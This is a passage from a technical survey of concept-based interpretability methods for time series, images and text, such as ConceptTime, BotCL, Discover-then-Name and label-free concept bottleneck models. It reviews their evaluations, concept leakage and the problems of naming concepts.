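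A direct test would be to give the classifier only the number of the nearest concept and measure how much accuracy falls. Abeywickrama and colleagues varied the statistics, the number of concepts and the method for placing cuts, but did not run this test. If accuracy fell little, a user could treat the sequence of concepts as a fair account of the information available to the classifier. A large fall would mean that the classifier depends on fine differences that the concept numbers don't capture.

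Whether such information counts as leakage depends on what the concept is supposed to mean. Parisini and colleagues compare a learned concept with the true one, but a group found by a mixture model has no true version. If "concept 2" means only whatever the system calculates for it, it can't contain anything extra. Once someone looks at a few examples and names it "rhythmic spikes", it has a meaning to be compared with, and the shares may well carry information unrelated to rhythmic spikes. ConceptTime adds text labels after training, and this kind of leakage becomes possible once it does.

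Class labels also influence the vocabulary indirectly, because the researchers used accuracy on validation data to choose the number of segments and which families of statistics to include. This is unlikely to be a serious leak, since a choice among a few dozen settings can't store the answers for thousands of examples. But it does affect what the concepts describe. One option was to use only the averages of the forecasts, which did best on UCI-HAR in the comparison above. On some datasets, choosing settings this way may therefore have produced "surprise" concepts that don't measure surprise.

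### What a clinician would learn

A neurologist using ConceptTime would typically learn that a certain fifth of a second of EEG belonged to concept 2, which is more common in seizures. De Felice and colleagues observe that clinicians may struggle to reason about "timestep 47" but can relate to "onset of tachycardia". Concept 2 falls between the two, because the moments it groups are alike in how a particular forecaster responded to them.

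The paper tests interpretability with figures and a deletion experiment. One figure shows that, of eight concepts, concept 2 is the most frequent in seizures and concept 7 in other recordings. Another shows the eight segments closest to each prototype, which share visible wave patterns. In two example recordings, five of the eight seizure segments fell where the forecaster predicts poorly, and seven of the eight non-seizure segments fell where it predicts well.

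In the deletion experiment, the researchers removed segments from the classifier's input, starting with those closest to a prototype, and measured how quickly the classifier lost accuracy. On Epilepsy, accuracy averaged 0.75 over the whole process, compared with 0.79 when they removed segments in random order. This is modest evidence that the classifier relies more on segments close to a prototype. It doesn't show that a person can understand those segments, and no clinician or other user took part in any of the tests.

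One could test the concepts with clinicians by showing them typical segments of each and asking them to sort new ones. But a clinician couldn't identify a concept from the segment alone. She would also need to see what came before and know what the forecaster expected. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that a flat stretch may be expected after a quiet period and surprising after a spike, so two segments that look identical can belong to different concepts. Segments that look different can also share a concept. This is a strength if the forecaster's reaction matters more than appearance.

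A neurologist's expectations may be quite different from the forecaster's predictions. The forecaster might fail to predict an eye blink during an EEG that wouldn't surprise a neurologist. It also trains on recordings that include seizures, so it may learn to predict some of their typical rhythms. Surprise also depends on the amount of training data. When the researchers increased it from 1% of the Epilepsy recordings to all of them, average surprise on new data fell by 0.8. For a well-calibrated forecaster, this corresponds to cutting the typical error by more than half. The classifier's accuracy with 1% of the labels rose by only 1.7 points, even though the added data would have considerably changed what "unexpected" meant.

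The length limits are also a problem for sleep data. Sleep-EDF has 100 measurements per second, so a segment of at most 40 steps lasts no more than 0.4 seconds. The slow waves that mark deep sleep are among the main patterns sleep specialists look for, and each lasts at least half a second. If the published limits apply to this dataset, no single concept can cover a whole slow wave, although a sequence of concepts might.

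Even good names for the concepts could mislead an engineer when the operating condition changes. On the bearing data, Abeywickrama and colleagues applied a model trained under one condition directly to the others, and it identified the fault correctly 67.6% of the time on average. When they kept the same forecaster and concepts but retrained the classifier on 5% of the labels from the new condition, the average rose to 91.1%. The concepts still helped to tell the faults apart, but their relationship to the faults had changed. An engineer who had named one of them "inner ring fault" under the old condition could have misdiagnosed a fault under the new one.

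Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of each prototype depends on human interpretation after training, and that a prototype may reflect a sensor artefact as easily as a physiological event. An investigator can start with the statistics, checking whether a concept has an unusually high error frequency or a late peak in surprise. A clinician at the bedside would probably find the segment's location most useful, because she would know where in the recording to look.

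### Concepts that start as sentences

It is possible to avoid annotation and still begin with a readable statement. Ferfoglia, Saveri and colleagues (2024), in *ECATS*, use formulas from signal temporal logic, a language that engineers developed for describing how signals should behave over time. For example, the formula

F[0,10] (T ≥ 25 ∧ G[0,60] T ≥ 22)

means that a room will reach 25 degrees within 10 minutes and then stay at 22 or above for the next 60. F stands for "at some point" and G for "throughout".

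Their program generates simple formulas, discards those that behave too much like others, and keeps 5,000 as concepts. A network then learns which concepts help distinguish normal signals from faulty ones. On 200 signals from a train's cruise control, it was right 96.5% of the time. Nobody needs to label the signals with these concepts, because a computer can check whether each formula is true of a signal.

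However, besides whether a formula is true, the network uses its robustness, which measures how far the signal is from making the formula false. One explanation for a faulty signal was that it stayed at or below 37.3 throughout the first 24 time units. This was true of every signal in the dataset, faulty or normal, so the explanation doesn't separate the two classes. The formula's robustness, which is 37.3 minus the signal's highest value, does separate them. A signal that peaked at 25 would score 12.3, and one that peaked at 36 would score 1.3.

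Ferfoglia and colleagues fix this after training by moving the threshold to 28.7 and negating the formula. The explanation is then that the signal went above 28.7 at some point, which is true of the faulty signals and false of nearly all the normal ones. This explanation is much better, and it separates the classes in the same way as the original margin. But the original formula shows that a concept can have an exact, readable definition and still influence the prediction through a number that the definition doesn't mention. A user who saw only that the formula was "true" would have missed the margin, which separated the classes.

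Combining readable formulas can also produce an explanation too long to read. *Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that combines such formulas to explain both single predictions and whole classes. Explanations of correct single predictions averaged between 4 and 9 symbols on three datasets, which a person could follow with some practice. The formulas for whole classes averaged 9 symbols on one dataset, 30 on another and 102 on the third, even after simplification. The system's accuracy averaged 64% over ten datasets, while at least one of its competitors reached 79%. Unlike ConceptTime's concepts, though, even the longest formula can be checked against a new signal without using a neural network's prediction.

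*When, How Long and How Much?* (Forest, Wei and Fink, 2025) defines each concept by a simple operation instead of a sentence. Its model, MAGNETS, predicts a number, such as a wind turbine's daily output, from a time series. A neural network highlights certain time steps in each channel, and the model adds up the signal's values at those steps. Each concept is a weighted sum of these totals, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the concepts. The model learns the highlighting and the weights from the target values, so the paper does not claim that the concepts are independent of those values.

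Because no real dataset came with the correct explanation, Forest and colleagues made artificial datasets. In the hardest, the target combined three totals, each taken only over the times when one channel was higher than another. MAGNETS predicted the target slightly more accurately than a black-box network, and the regions it highlighted closely matched the true ones. This is a stronger test than looking at typical segments, because the correct regions were known. On real data, its error ranged from nearly equal to the black box's on wind power to three times as high on benzene concentration.

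An engineer can easily verify which values a MAGNETS concept adds up, but not why the network highlighted those time steps. If a signal has the values 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, the network can reach a total of 10 by highlighting either 2 and 8 or 2, 3 and 5. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore compute the answer first and then highlight time steps that add up to it. There is no sign of this in the artificial data. On a real series, the engineer could check for it by trying to state a rule that the highlighted regions follow, such as "whenever the load is above half", and testing that rule on new data.

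## Concepts discovered in images and text, then named or left unnamed

Concepts such as "beak" in a photograph or "sarcasm" in a document can't be computed from timing or a known formula. Without human labels, the usual approach is to let a network find its own concepts while it learns to classify or compress the examples. Some methods then leave readers to work out what each concept means, while others name it automatically.

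### Many sets of concepts fit the same data

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that data alone cannot tell an algorithm which concepts a person would use. A simple case shows why. Suppose two factors generate a set of pictures, the size of an object (z₁) and its brightness (z₂). They vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

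u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

A large, bright object at z = (1, 1) becomes u = (1.41, 0), and a large, dark one at (1, −1) becomes (0, 1.41). Both u₁ and u₂ still have a variance of 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₂, so it is zero, and for bell curves like these, zero covariance means they are independent. So u₁ and u₂ have exactly the same statistics as size and brightness, and a model built on them can produce the same pictures equally often. The pictures alone give an algorithm no basis for choosing size and brightness over u₁ and u₂, even though u₁ and u₂ each mix the two.

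The theorem applies to any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution. There are infinitely many ways to mix all the factors together without changing their overall distribution. This is easiest to see with bell curves, because they look the same from every angle. So even if an algorithm finds the factors a person would use, there is an equally good account of the data in which every concept is a mixture of them.

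Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that discovery can work on real data, which may have structure that an algorithm can exploit if its designers build in the right assumptions. A common assumption is sparsity, meaning that only a few concepts are active in each example. A photograph with a visible beak but no visible wings has the values (1, 0). After the rotation it would have (0.71, 0.71), so a penalty on the sum of these values would favour the original concepts. But if beaks and wings nearly always appear together, most photographs have the values (1, 1). These become (1.41, 0) after the rotation, so the same penalty favours a single merged concept. Sparsity therefore helps to separate things that occur separately, but it can merge things that usually occur together, even when people have different words for them.

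The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with known factors. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Without labels for the true factors, the researchers could not reliably pick out the good models. These models were small by today's standards, but the theorem doesn't depend on a model's size.

### Self-explaining networks

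Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced the self-explaining network in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They started from linear regression, replaced the raw inputs with learned concepts and allowed the weights to change from one example to the next:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

Here h(x) measures how strongly each concept is present, and θ(x) gives its weight for this input. If two concepts have values of 0.9 and 0.2 and weights of 2 and −1, they contribute 1.8 and −0.2, for a total score of 1.6.

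Neural networks compute both parts, so without further limits the weights could do all the work. One concept could stay at 1 for every input while its weight simply gave the answer. Training therefore minimises

classification loss + λ × stability loss + ξ × reconstruction loss.

The stability loss makes the model behave almost like a linear one around each example. It compares how the output responds to a small change in the input with how it would respond if only the concepts changed and the weights stayed fixed. The weights can still differ between distant examples, so the same concept may count for a class in one image and against it in another. The reconstruction loss measures how well a second network can rebuild the input from the concept values.

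Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted the concepts to have three properties. Fidelity means that the concepts preserve the relevant information, which the reconstruction loss is meant to ensure. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to describe an input, which the researchers promoted through sparsity. Grounding means that a person can understand a concept immediately. No part of the loss encourages grounding, so they instead showed readers the few training examples on which each concept had its highest values. For a network that read handwritten digits, one concept's top examples shared a diagonal stroke and were mostly 7s, while another's were stylised 2s.

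Top examples are the standard way to present a discovered concept, but they show only one end of its range. The top examples for the shuffled colour unit from the discussion of alignment would all be purple, so a person would reasonably call it "purple" and not guess that it also has a high value for pure red. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) counts this ambiguity among the most fundamental problems with unsupervised concepts, because readers have to work out for themselves what the examples have in common.

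### Marking where a concept appears

*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces BotCL, a model that shows readers where it finds each concept by highlighting that region of the image. BotCL compares a learned vector for the concept with every part of the image and turns the total match into a value between 0 and 1. A single linear layer then predicts the class from these values. Additional losses encourage each concept to look similar across images and distinct from other concepts.

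For photographs, another loss pushes concept values closer together for images of the same class and further apart for images of different classes. Nobody labels the concepts, but the class labels strongly influence them. The model identified 74.0% of birds correctly, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary network and 64.2% for a self-explaining one.

BotCL's accuracy fell when the researchers forced the concept values closer to 0 or 1. They say the values also encode information such as how much of the image a concept occupies. This extra information is leakage if a concept is supposed to mean only that a part is present.

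To test whether people could understand the concepts, Wang and colleagues showed online workers a set of images with one concept's regions highlighted. The workers chose phrases from a fixed list to describe what the regions had in common, or answered "None of them". Twenty people judged each handwritten-digit concept, and 30 judged each bird concept. For comparison, others saw random scribbles or regions that the researchers had marked by hand.

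| Images | Highlighted regions | Chose a phrase | Pairs who agreed | Overlap between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Marked by hand | 100% | 84% | 0.07 |
| Digits | BotCL | 83% | 58% | 0.20 |
| Digits | Random scribbles | 12% | 16% | 0.44 |
| Birds | Marked by hand | 95% | 60% | 0.51 |
| Birds | BotCL | 87% | 53% | 0.55 |
| Birds | Random scribbles | 21% | 20% | 0.57 |

People saw something consistent in BotCL's regions, and for the birds they agreed almost as often as they did for regions marked by hand. The last column measures how often different concepts got the same descriptions, so lower is better. BotCL's bird concepts did only slightly better than scribbles on this measure, but the hand-marked ones weren't much better either, so the phrase list may partly explain the result.

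The study tests whether people can describe the highlighted part of an image, but not whether they can tell what in it the model responds to. A highlighted head might matter because of its colour, the shape of the beak or the sky behind it. Everyone could choose a phrase for "head" and still be wrong about which of these changes the concept's value.

Concepts that are good for classifying images are not always the ones a person would separate. In one experiment, each artificial image contained some of 15 shapes, and five of the 15 determined its classes. BotCL was 99.8% accurate, but one concept usually covered several shapes. A simple clustering method was only 75% accurate, but it scored 0.98 against BotCL's 0.74 on a measure of whether each concept covered only one shape.

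### Concepts with 128 extra numbers

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single number per concept holds too little information. In its Learnable Concept-Based Model, each concept has an on-off switch and 128 numbers that describe how the concept appears in the image. For the concept "vehicle", these might capture colour and size. A network uses the numbers to calculate the concept's weight for each class, and the model makes its prediction by adding up the weights of the concepts that are switched on.

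With only 30 concepts for 200 classes of object, this model was 57.8% accurate, compared with 57.6% for an ordinary network and 33.6% for the better version of BotCL. The drawback is that two photographs can have exactly the same concepts switched on and still get different answers, because the 128 numbers behind each switch differ. A user can see how much "wings" contributed to a prediction but not what about the wings mattered.

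The model's concepts matched human ones best on handwritten digits. Although the researchers trained it only to classify digits as odd or even, its ten concepts came to match the ten digits fairly well, scoring 0.88 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1. However, the researchers had set the number of concepts to ten, just as they set it to 14 for a skin dataset with 14 types of lesion and 112 for the 112 bird attributes. This choice builds in some information about how people divide the data. Even so, the bird concepts scored only 0.55 after the researchers had paired them with the human attributes they matched best.

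De Santis and colleagues also ran a study in which 72 people answered 18 questions each, half about the researchers' own model and half about BotCL. In one kind of question, participants looked for the intruder among five images, four of which belonged to the same concept. In another, they chose which image completed a set of four, with wrong options taken from other concepts. In the third, they described a set of images in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern" if they saw none.

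Participants were up to 25 percentage points more accurate at finding the intruder with the new model than with BotCL, and up to 64 points more accurate at completing the set. Their descriptions were also more alike, by up to 0.35 on a measure of similarity in meaning. These are the largest gaps on any dataset, so the typical improvement was smaller.

Finding an intruder shows that the other images have something in common, but not that the participant has identified what the model responds to. In the researchers' sample question, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. A participant who thinks the concept is "not a bird" and one who thinks it is "pale fur" would both answer correctly.

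The naming questions come closer to testing meaning, but they compare people's descriptions with one another, not with the model's behaviour, so people can agree on a wrong description. For example, when the researchers trained a model to add two handwritten digits, the images with the highest values for the concept "9" all contained two 9s. Participants who saw only those images might all have written "two nines", although the concept is supposed to detect a single 9.

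In another example from De Santis and colleagues, a concept whose top examples are trucks also activates on an ordinary photograph of a turtle. They call this activation incorrect, but there is no label to check it against. It is an error only if the concept means "truck". The concept might instead represent some texture or outline that trucks and this turtle share, in which case the name is wrong.

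### Predicting what a text classifier will say

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* includes a test of whether concepts help people predict a model's output. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) built ECO-Concept, a text classifier with 20 concepts that highlight words instead of image regions. During training, the language model GPT-4o reads the ten passages that most strongly activate a concept and tries to summarise what they have in common. A smaller version of GPT-4o then uses the summary to mark relevant words in other passages. Training pushes the concept's highlights towards those marks, or towards zero if GPT-4o found no common meaning.

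ECO-Concept goes further than self-explaining networks because its training rewards concepts that are easy to describe. It also brings back concept labels, though a language model writes them. Even so, only 60% to 85% of its concepts had a clear meaning, depending on the dataset.

In an intruder test with four highlighted passages, participants were right 70% to 90% of the time on ECO-Concept's concepts across seven datasets, compared with 25% for guessing. The best of three other methods came close on two datasets, apparently trailing by one answer out of 60.

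For the prediction test, 24 people predicted the model's answers on beer reviews and news articles, first without help and then with one method's explanation. The table shows how often they were right.

| Explanation | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

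Predicting the output is more demanding than finding an intruder, and every method helped participants do it. But the explanations showed how much each concept counted towards each class, so a participant could see that most of the weight was on "positive" and answer "positive" without understanding any of the concepts. Sun and colleagues could test for this by keeping the weights and replacing the highlighted words with random ones. If participants did just as well, that would suggest the concepts had not helped them predict the output.

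### Names from the nearest word

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) named concepts automatically in *Discover-then-Name*, rather than asking people to interpret each one. They started with CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and text into lists of numbers, so that an image and a caption that fits it get similar lists. The version they used most turns each image into 1,024 numbers, which are hard to interpret one at a time.

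They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rewrite each list using 8,192 features, only a few of which are active for any image. A decoder rebuilds the original list by adding up one fixed vector per active feature, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × total feature strength,

so the SAE has to describe each image accurately with little activity. It learned from a large collection of web images without using any labels.

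Each feature's fixed vector has the same format as CLIP's representation of a word, so the two can be compared. Rao and colleagues compared each feature with 20,000 common English words and named it after the word whose vector pointed in the most similar direction. A linear classifier they trained on the named features was 72.9% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, compared with 73.3% for one trained on CLIP's original numbers. The features also worked well on three other datasets.

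This procedure always produces a name, because some word is always nearest. One feature was named "specified", although its top images had nothing obvious in common. The names also depend on the word list. Two features were both named "bridge" until the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, which gave them different names. When the researchers removed "bridge" instead, the features were named "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with well-known bridges of those kinds.

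To check the names, the researchers asked colleagues to rate 15 SAE features and nine of CLIP's original units, and received 22 responses. For each one, participants saw 12 top images and the assigned word, then rated whether the images shared a concept and whether the word described it. The SAE features generally scored higher on both. Features whose vectors were far from their assigned word often seemed to have no consistent meaning, while some others were consistent but badly named.

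The study's main weakness is that participants saw the word while judging the images, so the word may have suggested a pattern they would otherwise have missed. Asking them to write their own description first would avoid this. The top images are also the easiest cases. In a separate test on 102 labelled scene attributes, the attributes that the named features detected overlapped only 18.3% with those people had recorded, where 100% would be a perfect match. Using CLIP directly to detect each attribute gave 22.0%. Some of the mismatch may come from incomplete labels, but a name that fits 12 chosen images may not fit the rest.

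The best evidence for the names comes from an experiment that used them to choose which features to keep. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier to separate land birds from water birds, using photographs in which the background always matched the bird. They limited it to five features per class, then sorted those features by name into birds, such as "sparrow" and "gull", and everything else, such as "forest" and "beach". Keeping only the bird features raised accuracy on new photographs from 82.8% to 89.4%. For land birds photographed on water, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6%. Keeping only the other features reduced overall accuracy to 60.8%.

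A person could use the names to predict what would happen when the features changed, which is the hardest check for a meaningful concept. The test was fairly coarse because the names only had to separate birds from backgrounds, so a feature named "sparrow" would have passed even if it responded to finches.

### Names for features of an untrained network

Researchers name the features of language models with a method similar to the one ECO-Concept uses to write its summaries. A language model reads the passages that most strongly activate a feature and writes a description. It then uses that description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to other passages, and the interpretability score measures how closely the predictions match the actual responses.

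The score for a feature's description depends on which passages are used to test it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), scores were significantly lower when the test used only randomly chosen text than when it also included the passages with the strongest responses. The SAE features still beat the alternatives, but the higher scores overstated how well their descriptions worked across ordinary text.

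In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random copies had learned nothing, yet in many settings the SAE features from them scored about as well for interpretability as those from the real models.

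This probably happens because the text itself is highly structured. Even in a random network, every occurrence of "Tuesday" starts out as the same list of numbers, and some of that regularity survives in later layers. An SAE can pick it out as a feature, and the description "the word Tuesday" will then predict that feature's activity very well. The description is accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned.

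Heap and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every such result with one from a random network and measuring how abstract the features are. Their finding means that a high score is not enough to show that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. The features of trained models may still be meaningful, since one network could have features for individual words and another for sarcasm, and both could get the same average score.

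It is unclear how far this applies to *Discover-then-Name*. The names would almost certainly fail on an untrained CLIP, because its word and image vectors would be unrelated. The consistency ratings might be less affected, since even a random image network responds differently to dark and bright pictures. The study compared SAE features with the original units of a trained CLIP, which tests whether the SAE helps but not whether CLIP's training does.

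### What nobody would have listed

The main argument for discovery is that people who list concepts in advance can include only those they expect. Rao and colleagues add that a list may contain concepts the underlying network can't detect, whereas discovery starts from what the network already represents.

Some of the discovered concepts support this argument. On handwritten digits, BotCL found a concept that seems to represent the absence of the stroke that would close the loop at the top of a 7. When Wang and colleagues set this concept to zero and had the model redraw the digit, a loop appeared and the 7 looked more like a 9. Someone listing the parts of a 7 would be unlikely to include a missing stroke.

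Discovery can also reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't. De Santis and colleagues show a photograph of a cat that their model recognised partly through a concept for dark backgrounds. A person asked to list the features of cats would write "whiskers" and "pointed ears". A model restricted to that list might still use the background by encoding it in the value for whiskers, where nobody would look for it. An odd but visible concept is much more useful to someone checking a model for faults.

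The concepts that a model discovers may leave out what people most want to know about. Sinha and Zhang describe a case with dashboard camera footage in which the discovered concepts mostly captured the background and ignored red lights. The explanation exposed a dangerous fault if the model ignored red lights too, but it was misleading if the model used them without giving them a concept of their own. Which of these happened can't be determined from the list of concepts, but changing the colour of the lights and watching the output could show it.

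Naming is also hardest in the fields where discovery is most useful. De Santis and colleagues recommend their method for subjects that have no labels and that language models know too little about to label, but they acknowledge that automatic naming would also work less well there. An expert would have to name the concepts instead. At about two minutes per concept, a dermatologist could look through the top images for 14 skin concepts in half an hour, but the 8,192 features in *Discover-then-Name* would take almost seven weeks of full-time work, not counting the time needed to check the names against ordinary images.

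## Concepts labelled by a vision-language model

Nobody has to name 8,192 features if the concept words are chosen first and a machine finds examples of them. Researchers usually call these methods "label-free", which is slightly misleading because a vision-language model labels every training image for every concept. The model is usually CLIP, which learned from images paired with text written by people, so its labels come indirectly from human language. CLIP's scores are often also the only standard for judging whether those labels are right.

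### Training a unit to match a phrase

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) start by asking GPT-3 to list the most important features of each class, the things people commonly see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For a scuba diver, the answers included "flippers" and "a diving tank".

Filters then shorten the list. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck, GPT-3 produced 177 phrases. The researchers dropped three for being too long and ten for being too close to a class name, since using the concept "a cat" to recognise a cat explains nothing. They dropped another ten that nearly repeated other phrases, and seven that CLIP hardly detected in the training images. After training, they removed five more with a final filter.

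CLIP scores how well each phrase fits each training image, and these scores take the place of concept labels. The images also pass through an existing network, the backbone. On top of it, the researchers train a layer with one unit per phrase, so that each unit's values follow CLIP's scores. Let q be a unit's values over all the images and p the scores for its phrase, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training maximises

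sim = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖),

where the cube applies to each entry separately. An image on which both values are 2 adds 64 to the numerator, while one on which both are 0.5 adds only 0.016. Without the cubes, these figures would be 4 and 0.25. A unit can therefore do well by agreeing with CLIP about the most extreme images, even if it is unreliable about the rest.

The final filter removes units whose similarity to CLIP's scores is below 0.45 on held-out images. Oikarinen and colleagues use it to make sure the concepts are "truthful", but it measures only agreement with CLIP. If CLIP gave high scores for "a red head" to birds with red throats, a unit with the same error would pass the filter.

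A linear layer then predicts the class from the concept values, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. On ImageNet, the model had 4,505 concepts and was 72.0% accurate, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary network. On each of four other datasets, it was 2 to 5 points less accurate than an ordinary network.

Users can correct this model much as they would a supervised one. In one example, it classified a strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat, because the concept "a hat" had a value of 2.70. Setting that value to 0 changed the prediction to "strainer". But Oikarinen and colleagues standardise the concept values, so 0 means that the picture is about as hat-like as the average training image, and no particular value means that there is no hat.

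The explanations also depend on which phrases GPT-3 produces. When the researchers generated a new list for ImageNet, accuracy barely changed (71.9%), but the concepts and weights behind the same prediction could be quite different. Each explanation may be accurate for its own model, but it would be a mistake to read either list as the features by which one recognises the object.

To test the names, the researchers showed crowdworkers the ten images that most strongly activated each ImageNet unit and asked whether its phrase described them. The average rating was 3.91 out of 5, against 3.65 for automatically named units of an ordinary network. Crowdworkers disagreed with the phrase in about one rating in seven. Four of the researchers also rated a sample without knowing which model each unit came from, and gave lower averages of 3.66 and 3.30 respectively. As in the study of *Discover-then-Name*,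 people saw the name while they judged the images. The top images are also the ones where the cubed similarity gives the most weight to matching CLIP.

### Using raw scores or bounding boxes

*Language in a Bottle* (2022) introduces LaBo, which uses CLIP's scores as the concept values instead of training units to imitate CLIP, so CLIP has to run on every new image. LaBo learns only the linear layer that follows. Averaged over 11 datasets, it was 1.5% more accurate than a linear probe, and its advantage was largest when there was little training data.

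Neither method can guarantee that a phrase describes anything visible. For birds, the label-free model's vocabulary included "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", and LaBo's included "song is a trill". CLIP will score a photograph for any of these phrases. The scores for a phrase about birdsong may be useful if CLIP associates the words with species that sing that way, but the concept then detects the species rather than the song.

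Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) tried to prevent this in *VLG-CBM* by using Grounding DINO, a network that draws a box around each object matching a phrase. They kept the boxes above a confidence threshold and discarded any phrase that had no such box in any image. Each image then had a yes-or-no label for every remaining phrase, and the concept layer learned from these labels as it would from human annotations. They also trained on crops of single boxes, each labelled with only its own concept, which should make the units less dependent on the background.

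When each class could use only about five concepts, VLG-CBM exceeded the accuracy of earlier methods by at least 4 percentage points on every benchmark, and by 51 points in one case. Srivastava and colleagues prefer comparisons with few concepts because they proved that a bottleneck with enough random concepts can predict accurately.

The boxes make each label easier to check because they show what the detector found. However, the procedure searches each image only for the phrases that the language model listed for its class. If the list for crows includes "black wings" but the list for another black-winged species doesn't, the detector will never look for black wings on the second species, and the label for that concept will be "no". The concept labels therefore contain some information about the class before training begins.

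### Giving the models the experts' words

It is hard to tell whether a bad concept comes from a bad phrase or a bad detector. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) separated the two causes by giving label-free CBM, LaBo and VLG-CBM the vocabularies of datasets that people had already annotated. They left out *Discover-then-Name* because it can't start from a fixed vocabulary.

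The experiments used three datasets. Shapes3d contains computer-drawn scenes with 42 concepts, such as "red floor", and the task is to say whether a scene contains a red pill-shaped object. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict the recorded gender from 39 other attributes, such as "smiling" and "wearing necktie". CUB has 112 bird attributes.

Debole and colleagues first compared the machine labels with the human ones. Precision is the share of a machine's "yes" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it labels "yes". LLaVA is a vision-language model that answers questions about images.

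| Annotator | Shapes3d (precision / recall) | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

This supports the first of their two main findings, that machine labels can differ markedly from expert ones even when an expert chose the words. The quality of the labels also depends heavily on the dataset, since Grounding DINO came close to the human labels on birds but did badly on simple coloured shapes.

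Some of the disagreement probably comes from vague or subjective concepts. The Shapes3d vocabulary divides size into eight steps, including "slightly big object" and "big object", which a person would also struggle to tell apart from the phrases alone. CelebA's attributes include "attractive" and "big nose", on which people disagree. LLaVA also had some help, because the prompt gave it the correct class before asking about each concept. On CUB, it could therefore answer from learned information about the species, with little use of the photograph.

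### Four ways to measure a concept

For the trained models, Debole and colleagues measured concept accuracy with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over all concepts. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC in the ConceptTime tests.

Their leakage measure starts by ordering the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, weakest first. They train one classifier on the true value of the first concept and another on the model's computed value, then do the same with the first two concepts, the first three and so on. If the computed values predict the class better than the true ones, they must contain something extra. The score is

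leakage = sum of the positive gaps / sum of (1 − F₁ with true values),

where F₁ measures how well each classifier predicts the class and each gap is the computed concepts' F₁ minus the true concepts'. For example, if three sets of true concepts reach 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and the computed ones reach 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, the positive gaps add up to 0.4. The largest possible total is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, so leakage is 0.4.

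Disentanglement measures whether each learned concept predicts only one true concept. With four true concepts, a learned concept scores 1 if it predicts only one of them, 0.5 if it predicts two equally, and 0 if it predicts all four equally. The score doesn't depend on the learned concept's name, so one called "bangs" that responds only to hair colour would still score 1.

The last measure, the oracle impurity score, measures unwanted correlation between concepts. Baldness and beards may be correlated in the data, so a model's values for them may be correlated too. The score rises when the relationships among the learned concepts differ from those among the true ones, and 0 is the best score.

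In the table below, "CBM" is a standard model trained on human labels, and "Naïve" is a simple baseline trained on LLaVA's answers. Lower leakage and impurity scores are better.

| Dataset | Model | Class F₁ | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| | Naïve | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
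| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| | Naïve | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
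| | Naïve | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
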